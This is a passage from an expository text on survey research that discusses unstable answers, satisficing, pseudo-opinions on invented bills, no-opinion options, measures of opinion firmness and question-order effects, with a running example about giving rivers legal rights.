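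Zaller also added latent opinions to his account, which may not show up in polls until events prompt people to express them. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters cared so strongly, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Similarly, people might give wavering answers about the rights of rivers in general and still react strongly when a court stops their town from taking water.

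People can also give steady answers without much conviction. Zaller cites research by Gabriel Lenz which found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller also wrote that he had not fully explained the randomness in survey answers, and that researchers were far from knowing exactly what people mean by their answers.

### Answering with less effort

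The sampling model assumes that people look for considerations. Krosnick's theory of satisficing (1991) describes what happens when they make less effort. Respondents who are tired or bored may take little care over the four steps of answering and accept the first reasonable option, which Krosnick called weak satisficing. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment. They may agree with the statement, favor keeping things as they are, give every item the same rating, say "don't know" or pick at random. According to the theory, satisficing is more likely when a question is difficult and when the respondent has less ability or motivation to answer it well.

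Both theories expect poorly informed people to give less reliable answers, so that common finding doesn't favour either. Other changes to a survey should separate them:

- Reversing the statement about rivers should usually change the answer of someone who samples considerations, like Daniel, but not of someone who satisfices by agreeing, like Marta.
- If the question comes late in a long questionnaire, satisficing should increase whatever the earlier questions were about. In the sampling model, the content of the earlier questions matters.
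- An earlier question about farmers should affect Daniel more than Marta, who is not searching her memory for reasons.
- If respondents have a strong incentive to answer carefully, satisficing should decrease. Someone with four considerations on one side and three on the other may still waver.

Satisficing can produce stable or unstable answers, depending on whether respondents habitually agree or pick at random. It also overlaps with sampling theory, since someone who answers from the first consideration that comes to mind is both sampling and saving effort.

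### The same choice twice in one survey

People may change their minds in the months between panel interviews. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, a working paper dated May 2026, Jenke and King largely avoided this problem by asking the same question twice within one survey. Most of their questions showed a table of two invented candidates' characteristics and asked respondents to choose one candidate. The same pair appeared again after several others. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question.

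Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents chose differently the second time. Jenke and King compared this with a 1948 study that asked voters in Elmira, New York, about their choice of candidate twice, a month apart. Allowing for people who dropped out, they estimate that 11% to 33% of those voters changed their answer.

If people change their answers this often within minutes, real changes of mind can't be the main reason. The result is also a problem for the sampling model, because the considerations behind the first answer should still be fresh a few minutes later, so people should repeat their answers more often than they would after a month. However, choosing between invented candidates is different from saying how one will vote, so the comparison with 1948 is only rough.

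Jenke and King then tried to reduce the instability. They compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions that, for example, labeled the response options or simplified a double question. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell by slightly more for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They argue that better wording mostly removes bias that affects both answers equally, so it does little to bring the two answers closer together.

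Jenke and King also tested whether choices were unstable because different considerations came to mind each time. Some respondents saw the same priming question before both choices, for example one suggesting that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. The primes influenced people's choices, but using the same one both times had almost no effect on instability. Jenke and King conclude that changing considerations are not a major cause of instability.

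This is weak evidence against the sampling model, because the model does not predict a large effect. If Daniel is certain to think of farmers both times, his chance of changing his answer rises from 24% to 44%, because the prime brings him closer to an even split. If he is certain to think of pollution both times, it falls to 12%. In a population where people lean in both directions, most of the increases and decreases would cancel out.

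About half of the people who spent two seconds reading a choice changed their answer when the choice came up again, as they would if they had tossed a coin. That share fell as people took longer, and levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. Jenke and King randomly assigned time limits to check that the difference came from time itself and not from the kind of person who hurries. The share was again about 50% with a two-second limit, and fell to 26% with a six-second limit.

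Two seconds is too short to compare two candidates properly, so these choices probably had little to do with the candidates. This fits Krosnick's theory, as does the finding that respondents who said they were very preoccupied before the survey changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those who were not preoccupied, of whom 21% changed. But lack of effort does not easily explain why more than a fifth of people who took their time also changed. The researchers could measure only how long the question stayed on the screen, so some of these people may have been thinking about something else.

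Jenke and King also considered whether automated programs had answered some of their surveys. They used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to simulate 1,500 respondents with the same mix of backgrounds and political views as the human sample. The simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than people did, so the researchers think it unlikely that programs had seriously contaminated their data.

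The comparison makes contamination by language models less likely, but a simpler program that clicked at random would have raised instability. Jenke and King attribute the language models' low instability to a known flaw, their tendency to give answers that are too similar. Consistency is therefore not a reliable sign of a firm opinion.

### Whether people choose at random

Jenke and King conclude that much of the remaining instability comes from "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in the person rather than the questionnaire. They compare a survey to a medical scan, where even a perfect scanner would produce two different images of the same patient because blood flows and lungs move. A person with a real preference, they argue, will sometimes give an answer that doesn't match it, even when the question is well designed.

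Their most direct evidence comes from eight surveys that told respondents which candidate was probably better. In one, Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for the respondent and the country. Respondents knew nothing else about the candidates and voted in four races for different offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right in each race, but 45% of respondents did not do this. The average across all eight surveys was 50.5%. Some of the surveys first checked whether respondents understood the instructions and corrected those who did not.

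Jenke and King interpret this as probability matching, in which people choose each option about as often as it is likely to be the better one. If A is the better option 75% of the time, someone who always picks A will be right 75% of the time, but someone who picks A 75% of the time will be right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

Strict probability matching can't describe everyone in this survey. If each vote were an independent random choice with a 75% chance of going to A, only 32% of people (0.75⁴) would choose A in all four races, and almost all of the other 68% would divide their votes. In the survey, 45% departed from the best choice, which is to vote for A every time. That result would fit a population in which about two thirds of people match probabilities and the rest always choose A.

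But people who divide their votes may not be choosing at random. Someone may deliberately give one office in four to Candidate B, to hedge against a mistake or to avoid giving one side all the power. Another of the eight surveys let people divide ten votes between two candidates in a single election. A person who gives seven votes to A and three to B is not making the best choice, but may give the same answer every time. These surveys are good evidence that many people don't simply choose the likelier option. To show that people choose at random, researchers would have to repeat the exercise and find that the same people divided their votes differently.

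An eye-tracking experiment provides better evidence that something in the person varies. Jenke and King recorded where 609 people looked when they saw the same pair of candidates twice. To estimate the equipment's error, they also ran the same video of one respondent's face through it twice. People's eye paths differed between the two viewings about two and a half times as much as equipment error alone would explain, and people whose paths differed more were more likely to change their answer.

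This variation comes from the respondents, and it suggests a cause. People who look at different parts of the table will have different considerations in mind when they choose, so chance may affect what they notice more than how they decide. Zaller and Feldman proposed something similar. Jenke and King accept that the way people sample considerations may be one source of the randomness, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

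Their results also suggest that faulty questions may explain more of the changed answers than their conclusion allows. Hardly anyone changed their answer to a question about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. The larger number of options explains some of the difference, since a person choosing among seven points at random would change their answer 86% of the time. But Jenke and King themselves blame complexity and advise researchers to write simpler questions. The four improved questions show that modest changes to ordinary survey questions may not help much, but asking something simpler could still help more.

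### Unfamiliar moral questions

Jenke and King reject the idea that missing opinions cause most of the instability in survey answers, but their argument concerns major political issues. They accept that everyone lacks preferences or knowledge on some subjects. Part of their case rests on statistical corrections like Achen's, which can't distinguish a fixed opinion from the long-run average of someone who answers by tossing a coin. They also point out that attempts to persuade people usually fail. This suggests that people have real views on familiar issues, but it is little evidence about subjects like the rights of rivers, on which most people have no view to defend.

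Their main task also does not ask for a prior opinion, since nobody can have one about a candidate whom researchers have just invented. Most respondents have views about the characteristics in the table and can apply them to the new candidates, much as Daniel applies his principle to the river. The 23.0% therefore suggests how much constructed answers can vary even when people have relevant values and can see the information they need.

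If 23% of people changed their answer about the river, that would not by itself show whether they had values to apply, because leanings and random answers can produce the same rate. Reading time might help to separate the two. Someone who rushes through a table of candidates can learn more by reading for longer, but the statement about the river takes only a few seconds to read. Extra time will help a person who has never thought about rivers only if they have a principle or some knowledge to recall. If the share who changed their answer stayed near 50% however long people took, that would suggest they had nothing relevant to draw on. If it fell with time, some of them were probably working out an answer from their values. The researcher would also have to reverse the statement for some respondents, to detect people who agree with anything.

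Memory makes such an experiment harder to run within one survey. People easily forget one table of invented candidates among several, but they would probably remember a question about whether a river can go to court. A researcher could wait a few weeks before asking again, but the first question might lead some respondents to form an opinion in the meantime.

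## Evidence from invented issues, no-opinion options and questions about certainty

Interviewing people twice leaves some doubt about whether they had an opinion before the first interview. Asking about a law that does not exist removes that doubt, because nobody can already have an opinion on it. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether they favoured repealing the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to a news item, University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions".

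### Laws that nobody knows

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments at about the same time, asking about two real pieces of legislation, on agricultural trade and monetary control, that they expected almost nobody to know. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that about a third of people gave an opinion in these experiments too. In both sets of studies, the share fell to about one in ten when interviewers first gave people the chance to say they had no opinion.

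Most people asked about invented issues said they didn't know, even when the question didn't offer that option. The often-repeated claim that 70% of the public gave a view on a fictional "Metallic Metals Act" is apocryphal.

The large effect of offering a no-opinion option suggests that many opinions on invented issues came from pressure to answer. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick reached this conclusion in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986) after running and repeating an experiment with three invented issues. They attributed the pressure to the form of the question and to how interviewers handled "don't know" answers. In the early American studies, less educated people and Black respondents gave opinions on the unknown laws more often than others, but only when interviewers did not offer a no-opinion option. Bishop's team speculated that some Black respondents may not have wanted to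 admit ignorance to a white interviewer.

In August 2006, Sturgis and Smith had interviewers ask each person in a British survey about one of two invented bills, a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill. Interviewers showed a card with five positions, from strong support to strong opposition. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded it when people said it. Only 15% took a side on the monetary bill and 11% on the agricultural one.

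The British may be more willing to admit ignorance, but Sturgis and Smith think a more likely explanation is the card, which offered a middle position that the earlier studies had not. Between a fifth and a quarter of the British respondents chose "neither support nor oppose". Together with those who took a side, they make up about 35% for each bill, close to the American third. A similar share of people in both countries may have been unwilling to say "don't know", with most of those in Britain choosing the neutral position instead.

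### Guesses about what a bill would do

Converse's model, in which people answer as if tossing a coin, does not fit these results well. The monetary bill had twice as many supporters as opponents. A fair coin would not produce that split, although a habit of agreeing could. Party differences are harder to explain as chance. Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to support the agricultural bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that they thought it was about aid and debt relief for poor countries, a prominent issue at the time that had more support on the left. Labour supporters were less likely than others to support the monetary bill, perhaps because it sounded like a cut in public spending, but that difference was not statistically significant.

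Sturgis and Smith admit that these explanations are speculative. They developed them after seeing the results, and nobody asked respondents what they thought the bills would do. Schuman and Presser had somewhat more direct evidence, because some of their respondents' remarks showed they were treating the question as one about a real issue. Answers also correlated with people's confidence in the government.

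People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on each of the two British bills. For the agricultural bill, each step up the scale of interest multiplied the odds of giving an opinion by about 2.5, which would raise a 5% chance to 12%. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion, though this was clear only for the agricultural bill.

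The link with interest was also stronger when interviewers asked about interest first, though again this was clear only for the agricultural bill. People who have just said they follow politics closely may find it awkward to say they have never heard of a bill. Political surveys often ask about interest near the beginning, which may lead some people to claim opinions they don't have.

Converse's definition makes every opinion on an invented bill a non-attitude. Suppose Daniel guesses that the Monetary Control Bill would cut public spending, and says he opposes it because he opposes cuts. He has constructed an answer from a view he already held. His answer is fairly good evidence of what he thinks about spending, but not of what he thinks about the bill, because he guessed its contents. The statement in the question about rivers described what the law would do, so he could apply his principle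 to the actual proposal.

Moral questions are usually more like the one about rivers, because they describe an act and often say whom it harms, whereas an invented bill has only a name. Researchers could invent an act that nobody had ever considered, but most people would still have some value to apply to it, so a high rate of answers would not mean that the answers were empty. The experiments with invented bills show how readily people answer with almost no information, but not how many people answering a moral question have nothing relevant to draw on.

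### What a no-opinion option removes

When a survey asks about a bill that does not exist, it misses no real opinions if people choose "no opinion". On a real issue, people who have an opinion may also choose that option to avoid the effort of reporting it, which would be a form of satisficing.

In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues published nine experiments, from three household surveys, comparing questions with and without a no-opinion option. People chose the option more often if they had less education, answered in secret rather than aloud, were asked the question late in the survey, or put little effort into answering.

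Some of these findings fit either explanation. Less educated people may put less effort into a questionnaire, but they may also have fewer opinions on its subjects. People answering in secret may feel less obliged to think, or less embarrassed to admit that they have no view. The effect of a question's position is better evidence of satisficing, because answering earlier questions tires people but doesn't take away their opinions.

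Krosnick and colleagues also tested whether offering a no-opinion option improved the remaining answers. If the option mainly removes people who have no opinion to report, omitting it should make answers less consistent over time and less responsive to changes in the question that ought to matter. Omitting it had neither effect. The researchers concluded that the option may not improve the data and may keep a survey from recording some meaningful opinions.

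These results are good evidence that many people who would choose "no opinion" can give a meaningful answer if they have to. They are weaker evidence that those people already had an opinion, since Daniel's principle would make his answers consistent and responsive even without one. A researcher who wants to know how people's values bear on rivers should probably leave out the "no opinion" option, since Daniel might choose it instead of answering. If the researcher wants to know what the public already thinks about the rights of rivers, Daniel would be right to choose it.

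The cost of the option also depends on how many people have a prior opinion to lose. Suppose that people without one behave as Americans did with the unknown laws, so that a third answer when there is no option and a tenth answer when there is. Suppose also that one in five people with a prior opinion choose "no opinion" to save effort, a figure made up for this example. Out of every 100 people, a survey would then record:

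| People with a prior opinion | No-opinion option | Prior opinions recorded | Non-attitudes recorded | Non-attitudes as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 60 | 13 | 18% |
| 60 | Yes | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| 10 | No | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 10 | Yes | 8 | 9 | 53% |

On the familiar issue, the no-opinion option removes 9 non-attitudes but also 12 prior opinions. On the obscure issue, it removes 21 non-attitudes and only 2 prior opinions, so it is much more useful there, though over half of the remaining answers are still non-attitudes. Abortion is probably more like the familiar issue, and the rights of rivers are probably more like the obscure one.

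### One sample and three possible headlines

Cobb and Nance's trade survey shows how much the choice of format can matter. They did not offer a no-opinion option, partly out of concern that it discards meaningful opinions. Instead they offered a neutral position and, before asking about trade agreements, asked how much people thought about trade and how important it was to them.

17% said they thought about trade often or a lot, and 51% said rarely or never. Yet 52% called the issue important or very important, so at least a third of the sample called trade important but did not often think about it. Respondents can call an issue important with little effort, and it may seem rude to tell an interviewer that it isn't.

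A newspaper could have reported from this one survey that most North Carolinians were neutral about trade agreements, that most favoured them, or that people who thought about the issue opposed them by about two to one, depending on which answers it counted. The two-to-one ratio comes from only about 113 people, some of whom were neutral.

Cobb and Nance also looked at how people planned to vote. In that year's Senate race in the state, Richard Burr supported free trade and Elaine Marshall opposed it. Among people who rarely or never thought about trade, 34% of those who supported trade agreements planned to vote for Burr, compared with 80% of those who opposed them, the reverse of what one would expect. Among people who thought about trade at least occasionally, 61% of both supporters and opponents planned to vote for him.

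Cobb and Nance take this as a sign that people who think about trade vote more in line with their views. However, if Burr did equally well among supporters and opponents, knowing a person's view on trade would not have helped predict their vote. The backwards pattern disappeared among people who thought about trade, but the expected pattern did not replace it. These people may have had real opinions on trade and voted on other grounds, so the comparison is little evidence of whether their opinions were real.

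### Asking people how firm their opinion is

Surveys can also let everyone answer and then measure how firm their opinions are. In 1981 the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White introduced a "mushiness index" that combined people's own ratings of how much an issue affected them, how well informed they felt, how often they discussed it and how likely they were to change their minds. Cobb and Nance describe a study of trade restrictions against Japan in which people with the mushiest opinions were uncertain and evenly divided, while those with firm opinions strongly favoured restrictions.

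Smith (1982), in *Attitude Constraint as a Function of Non-Affective Dimensions*, used a national survey to test ratings of this kind on abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to guarantee women and men equal rights in the US Constitution. People rated how important each issue was, how much information they had about it, and how likely they were to change their opinion. Smith reasoned that if people had real opinions on both issues, those opinions should be related.

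The connection was strongest among people who did not score low on any of the three ratings, with associations of 0.43 and 0.48 in two such groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among people who scored low on two of the ratings, it averaged about zero. The ratings seem to identify people whose opinions fit together. But the association was 0.22 among people who scored low on all three, when it should have been weakest in that group. Smith thought this might be a quirk of the data or a response habit. The test also favours people with a conventional combination of views, because someone who had thought carefully about both issues could support the amendment and oppose abortion.

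People can also misread a question about importance. In Smith's data, 73% of those who called the amendment one of the most important issues said they were very unlikely to change their opinion. The share was 34% among those who called it not very important, but 60% among those who called it not important at all. Opponents of the amendment were much more likely to call it unimportant. Smith suspected that many of them meant the country didn't need the amendment, not that they didn't care about the issue. Someone who thinks it absurd to give a river rights might likewise call the issue unimportant but have a very firm opinion on it.

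Researchers can also time the answers, on the theory that recalling an opinion is quicker than constructing one, but speed is an unreliable sign of a prior opinion. Ruth should answer quickly and Daniel more slowly, because he has to work out a view. But Marta may be as fast as Ruth because she agrees without thinking, and in Jenke and King's surveys the fastest choices were the most random. Ruth might also slow down to check whether the statement matches the law she read about.

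For moral questions, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues proposed measuring moral conviction, the extent to which people see their position on an issue as part of their core beliefs about right and wrong. They found that it was distinct from other kinds of firmness, since people with more moral conviction wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, even after the researchers controlled for how extreme, important and certain their opinions were.

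Moral conviction concerns why someone holds an opinion, not how long they have held it. Daniel first thought about the rights of rivers when he read the statement, but he could honestly say that his answer reflects a core moral belief. Ruth has held her opinion for two years, but she may support the law mainly because she thinks it will keep the water clean, and report less moral conviction than Daniel. A researcher who kept only the answers with high moral conviction might keep his and drop hers.

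### Whether firm opinions resist changes in wording

Survey researchers long assumed that people with firm opinions give the same answer however a question is asked. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) tested this with 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Random halves of each sample received different versions of a question or a different order. Interviewers then asked how strongly people felt, how important the issue was to them, or how certain they were. If the assumption was right, changing the question or the order should affect answers less among people with firm opinions than among everyone else.

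An experiment on abortion in August 1979 seemed to confirm this. Interviewers asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Fewer people said yes if the interviewer had just asked about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. The difference was much larger among people who found abortion a difficult issue than among those who were very certain of their views. But Krosnick and Schuman found little sign of this gap when they repeated the experiment:

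| Survey | Effect among people who were very certain (points) | Effect among people who found the issue difficult (points) |
|---|---|---|
| August 1979 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| January 1981 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| October 1981 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| July 1983 | 25.0 | 22.0 |

They attributed the first result to chance. Across all 27 experiments, some of which used two measures of firmness, 15 of the 31 comparisons went in the expected direction and 16 went the other way. On average, the effects were 0.4 percentage points larger among people with firm opinions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

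In some experiments, question wording affected people with strong feelings more than others. When interviewers asked whether people agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, more people blamed individuals than when they had to choose between the two explanations. In the first of four such experiments, the difference was 17 percentage points among people who felt quite strongly and 10 among the rest. The difference was also larger among people with strong feelings in the other three, but the gap between the two groups was never statistically significant.

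The evidence is less conclusive for question order than for the experiments as a whole. In the five experiments on order, the effect averaged 2.8 points larger among people with less firm opinions. Krosnick and Schuman's figures imply a standard error of about 4 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 points in the other direction to more than 10 points in this one. Certainty may reduce order effects, but it doesn't eliminate them. In the four abortion experiments, question order changed the answers of people who were very certain by an average of 14 points.

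Whether order affects uncertain people more also depends on how the effect is measured. In an experiment about whether America's oil would soon run out, switching the order of the two options changed the answers of 9% of the people who were very certain and 18% of those who were not. Krosnick and Schuman found no significant difference between the groups because their test compared odds. The odds of saying that the oil would run out rose by a factor of 2.4 among certain people and 2.2 among the others. Comparing odds allows for how few certain people expected the oil to run out in the first place. But a pollster who wants to know how many answers depend on the order would still care that the share was twice as large among uncertain people.

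The middle option was the one clear exception. In a question about penalties for using marijuana, offering the option to keep them "about the same as they are now" drew an extra 10% of people with strong feelings to that answer, and an extra 23% of those with weaker feelings. The two other experiments had similar results. Krosnick and Schuman point out that people who care less about an issue also tend to have more moderate views on it, so the middle option may describe their opinion accurately. This is a reason not to count everyone who chooses a neutral position as having no opinion.

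Krosnick and Schuman thought it unlikely that their measures of firmness were poor, because unreliable measures should have produced a weak but consistent pattern, and other studies had found that people who score high on such measures change their opinions less over time and are harder to persuade. They concluded that different changes in a questionnaire probably affect answers for different reasons, most of which have little to do with how firm an opinion is.

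A firm opinion does not help with every step of answering a survey question. In another of their experiments, far more people opposed allowing speeches against democracy than favoured forbidding them. The gap was 17 points among people who were very certain and 19 points among the others. Someone may be certain that such speeches are bad and still hesitate over the word "forbid".

In the abortion experiments, people rated how certain they were about when the law should permit abortions in general, but the order of the questions affected their answers about one particular case, a married woman who wants no more children. A person can be certain about the general issue without ever having considered that case. Part of their answer is then constructed, even though they have a real and firm opinion about abortion.

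None of these ratings directly measures whether someone had an opinion before the interview. An earlier study that Krosnick and Schuman describe came closer by comparing issues that people said they had never heard or read about with issues on which they said they had already made up their minds. As one would expect, the order of the answer options had a larger effect on the unfamiliar issues, but the difference was small, which suggests that the order can also influence people who already have an opinion.

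### Choosing a screen for a moral survey

Someone planning a survey on the rights of rivers might want to keep Ruth's answer, mark Daniel's as constructed and discard Marta's. The available measures would divide the three of them in different ways:

| Measure | What it can screen out | What it misses or loses |
|---|---|---|
| An invented bill elsewhere in the survey | People who claim opinions on things they can't know about | People who answer honestly that they don't know the bill, but agree with any statement about rivers |
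| No-opinion option | Marta, if she answers only because she feels she has to | Ruth, if she is tired; people who answer anyway |
| Stated importance or certainty | People likely to change their answer later | Effects of wording and order on people with firm opinions |
| Response time | People who answer too fast to have read the question | The difference between Ruth's quick answer and a quick answer from Marta |
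| Moral conviction | Answers with no connection to a person's principles | The difference between Daniel's new answer and an old opinion |
| Asking whether people had thought about the issue before | Daniel, if he remembers accurately and says so | Marta, if she says yes to this as well |

Only the direct question about earlier thought is meant to distinguish Ruth from Daniel, and its place in the questionnaire matters. If it comes after the question about rivers, Daniel has just worked out a view and may feel that he has always held it. If it comes first, as in Cobb and Nance's survey, someone who says they have thought about the subject may then feel obliged to have an opinion, much as people in Britain did after saying they were interested in politics. A researcher could put the question about earlier thought first for a random half of the sample and compare the two halves.

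## Evidence from changing the order of questions

Krosnick and Schuman found that changing the order of two questions about abortion changed the answers even of people who were very certain of their views. An order effect is therefore poor evidence that a respondent had no opinion. How to interpret the effect depends on why the earlier question made a difference, and experiments have found several reasons.

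### What a split-ballot experiment detects

In a split-ballot experiment on question order, a random half of the sample answers question A and then question B, and the other half answers B and then A. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should start out with similar opinions. If more people say yes to A when it comes first than when it comes second, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, asking B first has influenced some of the answers to A.

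The experiment can't show whose answers changed, because nobody answers in both orders. Suppose 60% of people agree that a river should have legal rights when that question comes first, and 50% agree when it follows a question about farmers in a drought. These percentages would be the same whether the drought question turned 10% of people against the idea and left everyone else's answers alone, or turned 50% against it and 40% in favour, changing 90% of people's answers.

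Similarly, an experiment can find no overall difference even when question order changes people's answers, because opposite changes can cancel out. The drought question might turn Daniel against the river's rights but lead someone else to support them by reminding that person that rivers can run dry.

Researchers could interview the same people again some weeks later and reverse the order of the questions. Some people would change their answers anyway, so a comparison group would have to get the same order both times. If 20% of the comparison group changed their answers and 30% of the others did, the new order would probably explain the extra 10 points. The researchers still could not tell which people in the 30% had reacted to the order and which would have changed anyway.

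### Treating two sides alike

In a well-known experiment from 1948, early in the Cold War, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back to their own countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. Among respondents who had already answered whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes to letting in the Communist reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the result in 1950.

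Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig later attributed such effects to a norm of even-handedness. A person who has just claimed a right for American reporters may notice that fairness requires the same for Communist reporters, while someone asked only about Communist reporters may think only about Communists. They found this pattern in a 1947 survey about money for political campaigns. Support for letting businesses contribute rose from 14% when that question came first to 24% when it followed one about labour unions, while support for letting unions contribute fell from 23% to 16%.

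*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) predicts this effect only when people accept the norm, prefer one side, and have not thought of the norm before the second question. The researchers repeated the campaign experiment in ten countries. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, people favoured unions, and support for business contributions rose by about 4 to 6 points when that question came second. In Denmark and Taiwan, people favoured businesses, and support for union contributions rose by about 5 points when that question came second. Germans, Norwegians and Swedes had no clear preference, and neither answer changed significantly. Iceland did not fit the prediction, because people there favoured businesses but support for union contributions did not change.

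These results are good evidence for the fairness explanation, because in most places the side that gained was the one people liked less. A general tendency to say yes to the second question would have helped both sides everywhere.

The norm can also produce an order effect among people with settled views. An American in 1948 might have long distrusted Communist reporters and long believed in equal treatment, without ever having to weigh one against the other. This person might say no when asked only about Communist reporters, but yes when asked about American reporters first. Both answers would draw on views the person already held, but neither would reflect a prior opinion on how to reconcile them. Averaging the results from the two orders would not reveal such an opinion either, because the resulting 55% would describe neither group.

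### A change in meaning or in the standard of comparison

In Schuman and Presser's 1979 abortion experiment, fewer respondents would allow an abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they were first asked about a serious birth defect. The share was 60.7% when the question about the married woman came first and 48.1% when it came second. Answers about the birth defect hardly depended on the order, with 84.0% allowing an abortion when that question came first and 83.0% when it came second.

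One explanation is that respondents assume, as people do in conversation, that the interviewer won't ask the same thing twice. A woman might want no more children for many reasons, including the risk of a birth defect. If the interviewer has just asked about birth defects, respondents may infer that the next question concerns all the other reasons. Someone who has long believed that abortion is acceptable only if the baby would be seriously ill could therefore say yes when the question about wanting no more children comes first and no when it comes second, because they understood the question differently and not because their opinion changed.

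The other explanation is contrast. Wanting no more children may seem a weak reason to someone who has just thought about a grave illness, just as a medium-weight block feels light after a heavy one. The respondent understands the question the same way but judges the reason by a different standard.

In 1985, Bishop and two colleagues tested the first explanation by asking people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman. Nobody mentioned birth defects, which counts against the idea that people had interpreted the question as including birth defects and then subtracted them. However, people rarely list everything that influenced an answer.

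Stark and colleagues repeated the abortion experiment with 14 samples in 12 countries. In every sample except Japan's, support for the married woman's abortion was lower when that question came second, by between 3 and 21 points. The researchers had expected no effect in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where nearly equal numbers accepted the two reasons for abortion when they came first. But support fell by 10 or 11 points in Denmark and Norway and by 3 in Sweden. The researchers concluded that both explanations might be wrong for those countries, and perhaps for others.

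That conclusion may be too strong, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how compelling someone finds a reason. A Dane may accept both reasons and still think the birth defect is a much better one. After considering the birth defect, the Dane might find the weaker reason not quite acceptable. Asking people to rate each reason on a scale would test this better.

*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) reports that the conventional advice is to ask general questions before specific ones, which fits these results. The specific question about birth defects gets about the same answers in either position, so asking the general question first influences the answers less. The answers to the general question are not necessarily truer in that order, because they only show what people say before anyone has mentioned birth defects.

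Schaeffer and Presser write in *The Science of Asking Questions* that order effects may also be weaker when respondents see the questions on a form instead of hearing them. But Stark and colleagues still found order effects, even though most of their samples answered at least partly online.

### When an earlier question pulls and when it pushes

Other earlier questions shift the next answer towards the one just given. In a December 2008 poll that *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% of those who had just been asked whether they approved of how George W. Bush was handling his job as president. "The way things are going" is vague, and after the question about Bush more people may have read it as a question about his record. They may also have kept the broader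 meaning but been thinking about Bush when they answered.

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed a general account of why an earlier question can move a later answer in either direction. They argued that people judge a subject by forming an idea of it and an idea of what to compare it with. If the earlier question brings up something that people include in their idea of the subject, their answer moves towards it. If they exclude it, their answer moves away, either because their idea of the subject has lost that part or because they now compare the subject with what they excluded. A question about a corrupt senator could therefore lower people's trust in politicians, because the senator is one of them, and raise their trust in a particular mayor, who looks honest by comparison.

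The same earlier question could make some respondents more favourable to the river and others less. Suppose a survey first asks whether chimpanzees should have legal rights, and most people say yes. Daniel may group chimpanzees and rivers together as parts of nature that can't speak for themselves, and become more favourable to the river. Another respondent may reason that a chimpanzee can suffer and a river can't, and become less favourable. The account explains both reactions, but to predict the result, a researcher has to know in advance how people will group the two cases.

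In 2002, David Moore reviewed order effects in Gallup polls and sorted them into four patterns by how the percentages for both questions changed. The table shows these patterns with figures from *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013), which counts only people who gave one of the two answers to each question.

| Pattern | Opinion | Share when asked first | Share when asked second |
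|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the two shares move closer | Bill Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| | Al Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast: they move apart | Newt Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| | Bob Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Additive: both rise | Many or almost all white people dislike Black people | 42% | 54% |
| | Many or almost all Black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
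| Subtractive: both fall | Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
| | Joe Jackson should be eligible | 48% | 36% |

Moore explained the consistency pattern by suggesting that many people saw Clinton and his vice-president as alike. The contrast example is the least secure of the four, because Dole's gain is well within sampling error and Gingrich's loss is only about twice its standard error. The additive pattern can't come from each answer simply moving towards the other, because then the higher share should have fallen. Perhaps thinking about hostility in one group made people think of racial hostility in general.

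Before each Hall of Fame question, the interviewer explained why the player was ineligible. Rose was accused of gambling on games, and Jackson of taking gamblers' money to help fix the 1919 World Series. People asked about Jackson second had therefore heard about both scandals, so question order was not the only difference between them and the people asked about him first.

### How often the two answers disagree

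Wang and Busemeyer found a regularity beneath these different patterns. For two yes-or-no questions, they predicted that the share of people who say yes to one and no to the other should be the same in both orders:

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

They call this the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". It can hold even when there are order effects. In Gallup's Clinton–Gore poll of September 1997, 50% of all respondents called Clinton honest when asked about him first and 57% when asked about him second. For Gore the shares were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, but 3 points when each was asked about second.

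To check the equality, one needs each person's pair of answers. About one respondent in eight did not say yes or no to both questions. The rest answered as follows:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is honest | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore is honest | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is honest | 28.9% | 21.3% |

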